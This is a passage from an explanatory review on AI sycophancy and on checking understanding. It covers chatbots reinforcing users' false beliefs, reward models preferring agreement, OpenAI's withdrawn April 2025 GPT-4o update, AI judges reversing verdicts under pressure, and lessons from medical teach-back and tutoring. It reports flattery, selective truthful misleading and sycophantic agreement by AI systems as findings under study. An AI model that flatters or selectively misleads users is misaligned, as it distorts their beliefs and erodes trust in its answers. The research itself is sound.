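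Two obvious remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. A chatbot limited to true facts still misled some users by choosing which ones to mention. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to be misled, and a very sycophantic chatbot misled them less than a moderately sycophantic one because they could tell what it was doing. But selected true facts misled these users more than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

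The model shows that careful reasoning isn't enough to prevent spirals if the chatbot is the only source of evidence. It can't show how common spirals are, because its simulated users can't ask a friend, look anything up or get bored.

Measured sycophancy depends heavily on the test. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found that 2.5% of responses were sycophantic in single exchanges and 7.0% in longer conversations. One of the five models stayed below 1% in both. Most sycophancy tests have been short or scripted, but *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last answer.

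### Early assumptions that persist

An assistant can also reinforce its own mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split detailed requests for code, database queries, summaries and other work into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models got the whole request at once. Putting all the pieces into one message restored most of the performance, so splitting the requests had lost little information.

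The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too early and then build on that answer even when later details contradicted it. The simulated user never said that an assumption was wrong and just gave the next requirement. Many real users also carry on without objecting. A model that treats this as approval of its draft will keep the error.

Repeating all the earlier requirements at every turn recovered some of the loss, and so did listing them all once at the end, but neither worked as well as starting fresh with the full request. The old answers were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore suggest that users ask for a summary of their requirements and paste it into a new conversation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well recover better.

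Estimates of a model's confidence may also help identify wrong answers that agree with the user. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave models suggested answers and found that accuracy fell as more of the suggestions were wrong. But after a standard statistical adjustment, the confidence estimates predicted which answers were correct about as well as they did without suggestions, and often better. Software could use such estimates to flag answers that agree with the user but have low confidence.

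### How approval shapes the next model

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. A separate model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict those choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that this model scores highly. If people favour responses that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree, and will then get more approval for doing so.

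In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this explanation by looking for features that predicted which response people chose in 15,000 pairs. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful responses.

The researchers then examined the reward model used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using it to pick the best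 of several responses reduced others. The assistant was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so human approval can't be the only cause.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found weaker support for the explanation. They used an automated grader that distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another collection, Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was also often strongest when the user was right.

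People may be less even-handed about their own affairs. On moral and personal claims that the grader judged wrong, the more agreeable response led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers to their own prompts. It trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. One possible reason is that an agreeable reply to someone's own claim flatters the person rating it, though the collections differ in other ways too.

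Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect outside training. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. So if an assistant saves a user's guess as one of the user's beliefs, it could bring the guess back in later conversations and agree with it again.

Removing obvious flattery from the training data may not stop the slower loop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned sycophantic agreement from other models' responses, although the data contained no overt examples of it.

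### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It still considers the ratings useful and notes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but it makes no such claim about a thumbs-up. This fits the pattern of a no being stronger evidence than a yes.

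Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it was deciding whether to release the update. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

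This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. User feedback helped end the episode too, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the update. People who like a reply at first may tire of constant praise within days, and a company that looks only at first reactions will miss that change.

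### More accurate but less liked

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Another was told to be mildly agreeable, a third to be strongly agreeable, and the default had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

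| Persona | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | Average gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

The last two columns come from experiments with people. In one, 200 participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the personas. They gave the objective persona an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. A company that chose between the two on these ratings would reject the objective persona, even though it was better at sticking to correct answers.

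That doesn't mean people prefer wrong answers, because the policy discussions had no right answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. The objective persona may also have sounded colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence. The agreeable personas scored no better than the default, so making an already agreeable model more agreeable seems to gain nothing.

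The outcomes are evidence against the strongest fears about agreeable assistants. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever persona they talked to. In the other experiment, 198 people revised short emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ measurably between personas. The estimates rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points from the default persona on the five-point scale, so any effect on these emails was small.

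People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default, but this difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of tests they had run. Batista and Griffiths found that an agreeable chatbot mainly preserved confidence that people should have lost. A user can therefore be too sure of a mistaken belief even if the conversation left their opinion unchanged and produced a good email.

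### Wrong labels that hardly show

If people sometimes approve the wrong response, a company would want its tests of the reward model to reveal it. Wu, whose participants missed 91% of swapped choices, also trained reward models on data in which a known share of the preference labels were wrong.

With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model picked the preferred response only 0.9 percentage points less often. But the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, the difference halved when 33% were wrong.

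Accuracy can hide the damage. These reward models learn score differences that match the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to another. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B. The odds are 9:1, so the difference should be 2.2. If 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, only 66% of them favour A (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the difference falls to 0.66. A still gets the higher score, so the model is still correct on an accuracy test, although the difference has shrunk by more than two thirds.

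Wu had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a model trained on the original labels. When half of a reward model's training labels had been swapped, the responses it chose were no better than random picks. Yet its own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so anyone who relied on them would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

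The 91% is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong, because nobody secretly swaps annotators' labels in normal training. Random swaps may also be less harmful than a consistent preference for agreement, which doesn't average out as a company collects more data. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People are probably most open to suggestion when two responses seem about equally good, so their errors may fall on the pairs where wrong labels do the most damage.

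### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Researchers often use one language model to play the user while they test another, because testing with people is slow and expensive. Companies also use models in place of people to judge responses. A simulated yes can replace a real one only if the model accepts the same misreadings that people do.

Wu tested whether fifteen models would go along with a false account of their own choice. Each model chose the better of two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other response. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. On this test, most models were far better than people at detecting a false account of their own choice.

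The models' advantage came partly from being able to reread their earlier reasons. When Wu had the models give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, and three other models also got significantly worse. Six models still caught nearly every misstatement, probably by rereading the two responses.

The models did much worse under open pressure. Wu correctly stated their choice, said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled this test for the other two). Giving way isn't always a mistake, since many of the pairs were close and a user's opinion is a fair reason to reconsider. But a judge that changes its verdict when someone disagrees adds little independent evidence. The models tested were older than the best ones available in late 2026.

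A simulated user could therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on how the assistant asks. It might reject a calmly stated misreading that most people would miss, then accept the same misreading after the assistant argues for it. Adjusting every result by the same amount wouldn't correct both errors.

Simulated users also tend to know exactly what they want. The one in Laban and colleagues' experiment had the complete request in its prompt. It never misunderstood a term, gave up in frustration or changed its mind about what it wanted. Laban and colleagues use it only to study the assistant, not to model how people behave. They think real conversations would probably go worse.

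Simulated users can usefully test whether an assistant keeps a wrong assumption after a vague yes, or drops a correct answer when someone objects, because researchers choose what the user says in those tests. When researchers want to estimate how often people approve misreadings, however, they are measuring the user's reply itself. Before using simulated users for this, they would need to show the same right and wrong restatements to people and to the simulated users, and check that the simulated users accept each kind as often as people do.

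## What have medicine and teaching learned from asking "do you understand?"

The easiest way for teachers and clinicians to check whether someone has understood them is to ask, but most people say yes, and many of them are wrong. Asking people to explain the matter in their own words reveals more and also helps them remember it, at least for a few days. When an AI assistant restates a request, it is in the position of the student or patient, and the user has to judge whether it has understood. Tutors and doctors are often bad at making that judgement about students and patients.

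### Students who said they understood

*Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) studied 27 undergraduates taking a research methods course. Three graduate students tutored them on topics that students usually find hard. The undergraduates had already had a lecture and a textbook reading on each topic. The researchers analysed 44 sessions of up to an hour each.

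About a third of the tutors' questions were of the "do you understand?" kind. Students said yes to 57% of these, said no to 7%, and didn't answer the other 36%. When they did answer, they said yes about nine times in ten.

A student's share of yeses had almost no relation to their exam scores (r = 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Students who more often said they didn't understand tended to score higher (r = 0.42).

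One explanation is that people need to know something about a subject to notice what they are missing. One student saw a graph whose lines didn't cross and objected that she thought they had to cross for an interaction between two variables to be significant. A student who didn't know what an interaction was would have seen nothing odd. Weaker students may also have noticed their confusion but hidden it, because admitting it shows their ignorance and can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

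The study had only 27 students, so the true correlation for noes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7, and for yeses anywhere from −0.3 to 0.4. The link between noes and final course grades was weaker (r = 0.20) and not statistically significant. Person and colleagues also calculated 20 correlations, so one might look convincing by chance. But they cite an earlier study of physics students that found the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

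These correlations compare students with each other, not individual yes answers. Nobody tested the students right after each answer, so the study doesn't give a likelihood ratio for a yes. Only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the tutoring sessions.

Students' answers to questions about the subject were more revealing. Students who more often gave vague or wrong answers, or none, tended to get lower exam scores (r = −0.52). Yet tutors seldom used such questions to check understanding after an explanation. *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) added sessions in which high school students taught algebra to younger pupils. It found that 92% of tutors' checks on whether an explanation had worked simply asked whether the student understood, and another 7% were easy follow-up questions.

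In one algebra session, a pupil twice told the tutor that word problems gave them no real trouble. The tutor then set a problem in which Dan earned 56 dollars, twice as much as Jim, and the pupil said, "I can't write the equations."

### How well tutors judge what students know

A tutor who distrusts a student's yes might rely on their own impression instead. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested how accurate these impressions are. Undergraduates taught eighth graders about blood circulation. Twice in each session, the student drew the path blood takes through the body, while the tutor drew what they thought the student believed. Equipment failures left 15 pairs with usable data.

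Tutors recognised 63% of the gaps in pupils' knowledge but only 7% of their wrong ideas. They identified a pupil's overall picture of how blood circulates 82% of the time when it was right, but 15% of the time when it was wrong.

The published percentages are consistent with 30 drawings, 17 showing the right picture and 13 a wrong one. On those numbers, tutors believed the pupil had the right picture for 14 of the 17 right drawings and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2 (82% ÷ 69%), so a tutor's belief that a pupil had understood was hardly any evidence that the pupil had.

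Tutors noticed none of their pupils' wrong ideas in ordinary sessions, and 13% in sessions where they could only prompt pupils to explain, without supplying any content. But every tutor did the prompting session second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Also, only five pairs from the ordinary sessions had usable data.

Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors’ Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, got a similar result with 22 tutor-pupil pairs in Germany. Tutors thought 82% of pupils had a correct picture of blood circulation, but only 36% did. Tutors who knew the subject better judged their pupils more accurately (the correlation was just under 0.5).

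Accurate judgements also went with better understanding among the pupils, but this doesn't show that judging well helps a tutor teach. Tutors who assume that everyone has understood will be most accurate about the pupils who have, so the link could appear even if judging well made no difference to learning.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that tutors assume students know what they have been told. Users could make the same assumption about an AI. A user who has just typed a request knows what they meant, and may read the AI's restatement expecting to find that meaning in it.

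### Patients who thought they had understood

Doctors overestimate patients' understanding too. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could state it correctly.

Patients also overestimate their own understanding. In *Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions*, Hvidt, Madsen and colleagues (2013) questioned 102 patients who had just left a short-stay unit in a Danish emergency department. Depending on the topic, 88% to 100% felt they had understood what staff told them. But only 78% of patients under 65 and 54% of older patients could correctly recall the instructions for their medicines.

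Hvidt and colleagues found that older patients were less aware of their gaps than younger patients. They don't report how many were unaware, but we can work out a minimum. If at least 88% of older patients felt they had understood their medicines and 54% recalled the instructions correctly, at least 34% were wrong to think they had understood. That is nearly three quarters of the older patients who couldn't recall the instructions. The same calculation for younger patients gives at least 10%, or nearly half of those who couldn't recall them. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier studies as showing that most patients are unaware of what they don't know.

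A patient who can't recall an instruction may have understood it and then forgotten it. Hvidt and colleagues also compared patients' answers with the discharge letter, which may include things that nobody said aloud.

In *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department*, Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues (2018) reduced both problems by having medical students listen to 100 discharge conversations in Ottawa and question the patients immediately afterwards. Two doctors then rated the answers, counting understanding as poor if the mistake could lead to harm. Among patients who had received the relevant instructions, 29% had poor or no understanding of their diagnosis, and 64% had poor or no understanding of when to come back.

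The observers also found that 42% of patients got no instructions on at least one of four topics: diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and when to return. A patient who was never told when to return can still truthfully say they understood everything the doctor said.

### The checks staff report and the checks on recordings

Before people join a medical study, staff must make sure they understand what they are agreeing to. O’ Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, surveyed 115 research staff in Ireland and the UK, and 101 (88%) said they check understanding. Those 101 could choose more than one answer about how they check. Asking participants whether they have understood was chosen by 89, encouraging questions by 93, and asking participants to explain the study back by 35.

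However, O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, which found that staff did nothing to confirm understanding in nearly 83% of them. The recordings were of different staff at an earlier time, and the people who answered the survey had volunteered to do so and were mostly experienced, so they may really check understanding more often. But staff may also remember a quick "okay?" as a check when a researcher listening to the recording would not count it as one.

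Even when staff do ask, participants may be satisfied with the information without understanding it. In a survey of 261 people in a cancer trial, also cited by O'Sullivan and colleagues, 91% were happy with how difficult the information was, yet 51% had misunderstood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Inviting questions can also miss misunderstandings, because people who have missed a key point may not know what to ask.

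### How teach-back works

In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to explain what they have heard instead of asking whether they understood it. As Talevski and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. The clinician explains something, such as how to take a medicine.
2. The clinician asks the patient to explain it back in their own words, or to demonstrate it.
3. The clinician corrects anything the patient got wrong or left out.
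4. The clinician asks again, and continues until the patient gets it right.

A typical opening is "I want to make sure I explained that clearly. Could you tell me in your own words how you'll take these tablets?" This presents the question as a check on the clinician's explanation, so patients who get it wrong have less reason to feel embarrassed. It also helps with patients who would say yes out of deference, because they have to describe what they'll do. A patient who thinks the dose is two tablets a day instead of three will probably say so.

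The last step matters because a correction can fail too. In one study reviewed by Talevski and colleagues, 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round everyone did. If a nurse had corrected the remaining patients once and then asked "is that clear now?", some of them might have gone home still using it wrongly.

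The check also works better after small portions of information. Egenberg, Lie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced teachers of clinical communication for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*. One advised giving information in small blocks and checking understanding after each. Another compared good explanations to throwing a frisbee back and forth, because the clinician uses the patient's response to decide what to say next.

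### Teach-back in an emergency department

Mahajan and colleagues tested teach-back at a hospital in Delft, the Netherlands. They first followed 239 patients who went home after the usual conversation with a doctor. They then trained the nurses and followed another 244 patients, whom a nurse asked to explain back their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to return. In both groups, a researcher then asked about the same four topics and telephoned two to four days later to ask again. The table shows how many patients had an incomplete understanding.

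| | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Any topic, straight afterwards | 49% | 12% |
| Any topic, after two to four days | 53% | 34% |
| When to return, straight afterwards | 41% | 8% |
| When to return, after two to four days | 51% | 30% |

Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of a discharge conversation that averaged just over three minutes.

The results straight afterwards make the method look better than it is, because patients had just rehearsed answers to the questions the researcher was about to ask. The telephone results are a fairer test. By then the difference between the groups had fallen from 37 percentage points to 19, which is still a large gain for so little time.

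The groups also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Mahajan and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, and 68% of the first group left during the department's busiest hours, compared with 44% of the second. Busy staff may explain things less well, although the researchers found no significant effect of the time of day in their statistical adjustment. The researchers also couldn't reach 19% of the first group and 11% of the second by telephone.

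Teach-back both tests and corrects a patient's understanding. The study measured patients only afterward, so it doesn't show how many misunderstandings the nurses caught. Some patients still had a gap minutes later, either because the nurse had missed a mistake or failed to correct it, or because the patient had already forgotten the correction.

### Effects on memory and on health

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back published up to July 2019, nine of them randomised trials. They counted 19 as showing a benefit. They rated four of the 20 studies as strong, nine as moderate and seven as weak. Eleven measured outcomes only straight after the teaching. The table gives some of the results, ordered from memory to health.

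| Outcome | Participants and design | Result with teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of care at home | 408 emergency patients with low health literacy, randomised | Better straight afterwards |
| Recall of diabetes information | 171 people with type 2 diabetes, not randomised | Better straight afterwards, no better after two weeks |
| Inhaler technique | 99 people with chronic lung disease, randomised | Score rose by 1.6, and fell by 0.5 with usual care |
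| Keeping to medication and diet | 83 people with type 2 diabetes, randomised | Better after six weeks |
| Quality of life | 80 women with postnatal depression, randomised | 124.7 points after eight weeks, against 115.0 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 23 people with heart failure, followed over time | Fell from 18% to 13% |
| Return to hospital | 469 people with heart failure, before and after | Fell by 12% after a year |

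There is fairly good evidence that teach-back improves what people can say or do shortly afterwards, but it is less clear how long the benefit lasts. The study of diabetes information compared teaching plus teach-back with the same kind of teaching alone, which helps isolate the effect of teach-back, and the advantage disappeared within two weeks. However, that study's design was weak, and the randomised diabetes trial, which used three teaching sessions, found better knowledge after six weeks.

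Repeated sessions also make the health results hard to interpret. The women with postnatal depression had two one-hour sessions on self-care. The sessions themselves could explain the gain unless the comparison group had equally good teaching and as much attention.

The evidence on returns to hospital is even weaker. If the rates in the smaller heart study describe its 23 patients, a fall of five percentage points is about one person. The hospital in the larger study introduced teach-back alongside online training, prompts in patients' records and a designated advocate on each ward. The study also compared different periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the result. The review may also have missed unpublished studies that found no benefit.

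### When the assistant explains back

In a medical teach-back, the patient explains the clinician's information in their own words, and the clinician checks the explanation. When someone gives an AI a request, the user has the information, so an assistant that restates the request is in the patient's position, and the user has to check the restatement.

The tutoring findings therefore apply both to an assistant's yes and to a user's. An assistant that answers "do you understand?" with "yes, got it" is like Person and colleagues' students, whose tutors could learn almost nothing from their yeses. A restatement is better because the user can check it. But a user who then says "yes, that's right" is most like a tutor judging a student.

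Graesser and colleagues recorded how tutors responded to students' answers, which gives an idea of how people judge answers in conversation. Tutors gave a negative or corrective response to 62% of answers that contained errors and to 4% of completely correct ones. They let the rest pass, which was 38% of the answers with errors and 96% of the correct ones. If we treat letting an answer pass as acceptance, tutors were 2.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as one with errors (a likelihood ratio of 2.5). They were about 16 times as likely to correct an answer with errors as a correct one. Tutors may have noticed more errors than these figures show, because some of the wrong answers they let pass may have led to a hint or another question.

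Even when tutors corrected a mistake, they often did it so gently that the student might not have noticed. One student called a bar graph a histogram, and the tutor replied "Allright, or a bar graph." Tutors began their response to 31% of wrong answers with something positive, such as "yeah" or "okay", and to 23% with something negative. A user might likewise answer an assistant's restatement with "great, just the drafts though", and an assistant that treats "great" as the answer will miss the correction.

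Users have some advantages over tutors. A user can compare the AI's restatement with the request, whereas a tutor has to infer what a student thinks from scattered remarks. Users who know clearly what they want also have more authority over what their request means than a tutor has over a subject like blood circulation. Tutors soften corrections partly to avoid discouraging students, and users have less reason to do that with software.

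However, clinicians who use teach-back are looking for mistakes and know which points matter, while most users just want the task done. Herppich and colleagues found that tutors with more knowledge judged better, which suggests that users will be poor judges of a restatement that depends on something they don't understand, such as what a command does.

A patient who hasn't understood may also hesitate or trail off, and in the tutoring study, vague answers were one sign of a weaker student. A language model can write a fluent restatement of a request it has misread, so the user loses that clue. The restatement can also leave the unclear part of the request unclear, as it did in the shared-folder example. The user may not question it, whereas a nurse who heard "I'll take the tablets as I'm supposed to" would ask how many and when.

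The benefits researchers have measured may not carry over either. Teach-back helps patients partly because saying something aloud helps them remember it. An assistant can usually refer back to the text of the request, so its main problem is interpreting it. The medical trials support asking for an explanation from whoever has to understand, but they don't show how often the person hearing it notices when it's wrong, which determines how much a user's yes proves.

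The comparison with patients is much closer when the assistant has information that the user needs. Suppose it warns that deleting the old files will also remove them from the team's backup. Here the user has to understand, and can click "I understand" without understanding, just as a patient can nod. To use teach-back, the assistant would ask the user what will happen to the backup copies. If the user answered that the team could still restore them, that would show the warning hadn't worked.

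## Which checks tell more than a yes, and when are they worth the trouble?

A check is better evidence of understanding than a plain yes if users respond to it differently depending on whether the assistant has understood them. Checks that can work this way include choosing between two readings of a request, judging an example and looking at a first result. These checks take more effort than saying yes, so they are worth asking for only when a misreading is fairly likely or would do real harm.

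The table applies five such checks to the shared folder.

| Check | What it would catch | What it can miss | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reading: "Only duplicate drafts, or every file unopened for a year?" | The wrong choice among the readings on offer | A reading the assistant hasn't thought of | One decision |
| Judge an example: "Should this signed contract go?" | A rule that gives the wrong answer for that file | Files unlike the example | One short decision per example |
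| Answer an open question: "Which files does the team no longer need?" | Readings the assistant hasn't thought of, and users who have no rule yet | Whatever a vague answer leaves open | Thinking and writing |
| Inspect the first ten files set aside | A misreading, or a mistake in carrying out the request | Problems that appear later | An interruption, and perhaps some work to undo |
| Compare the list of removed files with the request | Mistakes at any stage | Wishes the request never mentioned | The most reading, after the work is done |

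### Examples that separate two readings

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. A user could say yes to "I'll remove the duplicates" with either reading in mind, but if shown both results would pick only one.

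An example helps only if different readings of the request would give different results for it. Suppose a programmer asks for the elements that two lists share. A system called TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. The programmer says yes, but would say so whether or not they wanted repeated numbers kept, so the yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that point. TiCoder then asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The programmer says no, which shows that each shared number should appear only once.

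To find useful examples, TiCoder writes several candidate programs and several test cases, and runs every program on every test. It then scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail:

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

A test that one program passes and two fail scores 0.5, and a test that all three pass scores 0. If a test splits the candidates evenly, either answer eliminates half of them. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar approach, which estimates how much the answer to each test would narrow down the candidates. Neither approach helps if all the candidates are based on the same misreading.

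Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, the assistant had five candidate programs, four of them faulty, and the programmer had to say which one, if any, was correct. One version of the assistant showed all five. The other two first asked about two test cases and removed any program that conflicted with the answers.

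| What the programmer did first | Correct verdicts | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Said whether a proposed test result was right | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the test result | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% is too large to be chance, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time could be chance. Both kinds of question reduced mental load, so the extra step didn't feel like extra work. But the researchers picked tests they knew would expose at least one faulty program, and they gave the programmers a written description of what the program should do. In everyday use, the tests would be less reliable and the user's idea of the task might be vaguer.

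Supplying an answer can be harder than judging one. In one task, programmers had to find the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, though, everyone shown the two proposed results correctly rejected both.

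A mistaken answer does more damage here than in a survey, because TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with it, including the correct one. Users therefore need a way to skip a test they are unsure about. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users who never made mistakes, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points on average, though real users would presumably gain less.

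Checking can take only a few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier evaluation with older models, found that TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched what the user wanted. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with asking the user to approve every test, to see how many interruptions the questions save and how many errors they let through.

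Examples can also expose gaps in a rule that looks complete. Lahiri describes a formal rule for the shared-elements problem that expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists, and no number to appear twice. An automated check found that an empty result would also satisfy it. A user who approves "I'll delete only files the team doesn't need" has the same problem, since an assistant could keep that promise by deleting nothing.

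An open question is most useful when the assistant has no good guess to offer. But language models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). If the assistant asks "Can you tell me more about what you need?", the user may repeat "a tidy folder" in more words without adding any detail.

### Comparing the result with the request

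A comparison at the end can catch mistakes the assistant made during the work, which a question beforehand cannot. But the user has to understand the result first, and many people who ask an AI for a program can't read code. If they rely on the AI's summary, the summary may leave out the detail that is wrong.

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate LLM-generated code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description stays faithful to the code. A language model then compares the description with the user's request and highlights lines that may not fit. For each highlighted line, the user can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they meant. Finally, software checks details that users can't be expected to judge, such as whether the code uses a library correctly.

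The researchers first studied about 200 bugs from each of two models. About 82% to 83% were visible in the plain-language account, and most of those were clear from the faulty line and a few lines around it. But between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something out. For example, a program might discard records that the user expected to keep. To notice such a bug, the user has to compare the result with what they wanted, because it doesn't contradict anything they typed.

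With this system, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The system also repairs and checks code automatically, so these figures don't show how often users approved a wrong line. Highlighting may lead people to skip the other lines, including any with a mismatch the model failed to flag.

In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) point out that people have to notice an AI's choice before they can judge it. Glassman once searched for how the chance of having twins changes with age, and an AI answer gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35. A second answer on the page seemed to confirm this because it had taken the same numbers from the same website. According to the website, the rates applied only to assisted reproduction. It also listed an even higher rate for younger women, which both answers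 had left out. Nothing in the answers looked wrong, so only a comparison with the source could reveal the problem. The browser made that comparison easy by scrolling to the quoted passage and highlighting it.

### Animations that link a prompt to its response

Wu and Masson (2026), in *AInimation*, tried to make comparison easier with short animations. Words from the prompt move to the parts of the response where they apply, deletions flash red and additions flash green. If the user asked for five sentences, an overlay marks the five sentences. Sixteen people tried both the animations and responses that appeared instantly, with the same total viewing time for each.

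In one experiment, participants rated how confident they were that a response had followed a particular instruction. The animations raised their confidence by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, or about 20%. The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect, but every response had followed its instruction. The extra confidence was therefore justified, but the experiment couldn't show whether animations help people detect errors. Animations that made every response look right, even the wrong ones, could have produced the same result.

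Two other experiments did measure accuracy. When participants pointed to where parts of the prompt had ended up in the response, animations reduced their average error by 43%. Animations also helped them estimate how much the AI had added and removed, reducing the average error for corrected text from 7.8 words to 1.9. Animations may well help people catch some misreadings, since someone who asked for a change to one sentence has good reason to object if they see edits all over the page. To test this, researchers would have to include responses that break the instruction.

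The animation can also be wrong, because software has to work out which part of the prompt led to which part of the response. In a small test of an automatic method, between 59% and 100% of the animations fitted the researchers' definitions, depending on the type. Wu and Masson considered most of the poor ones pointless but not misleading.

### How often to check a long task

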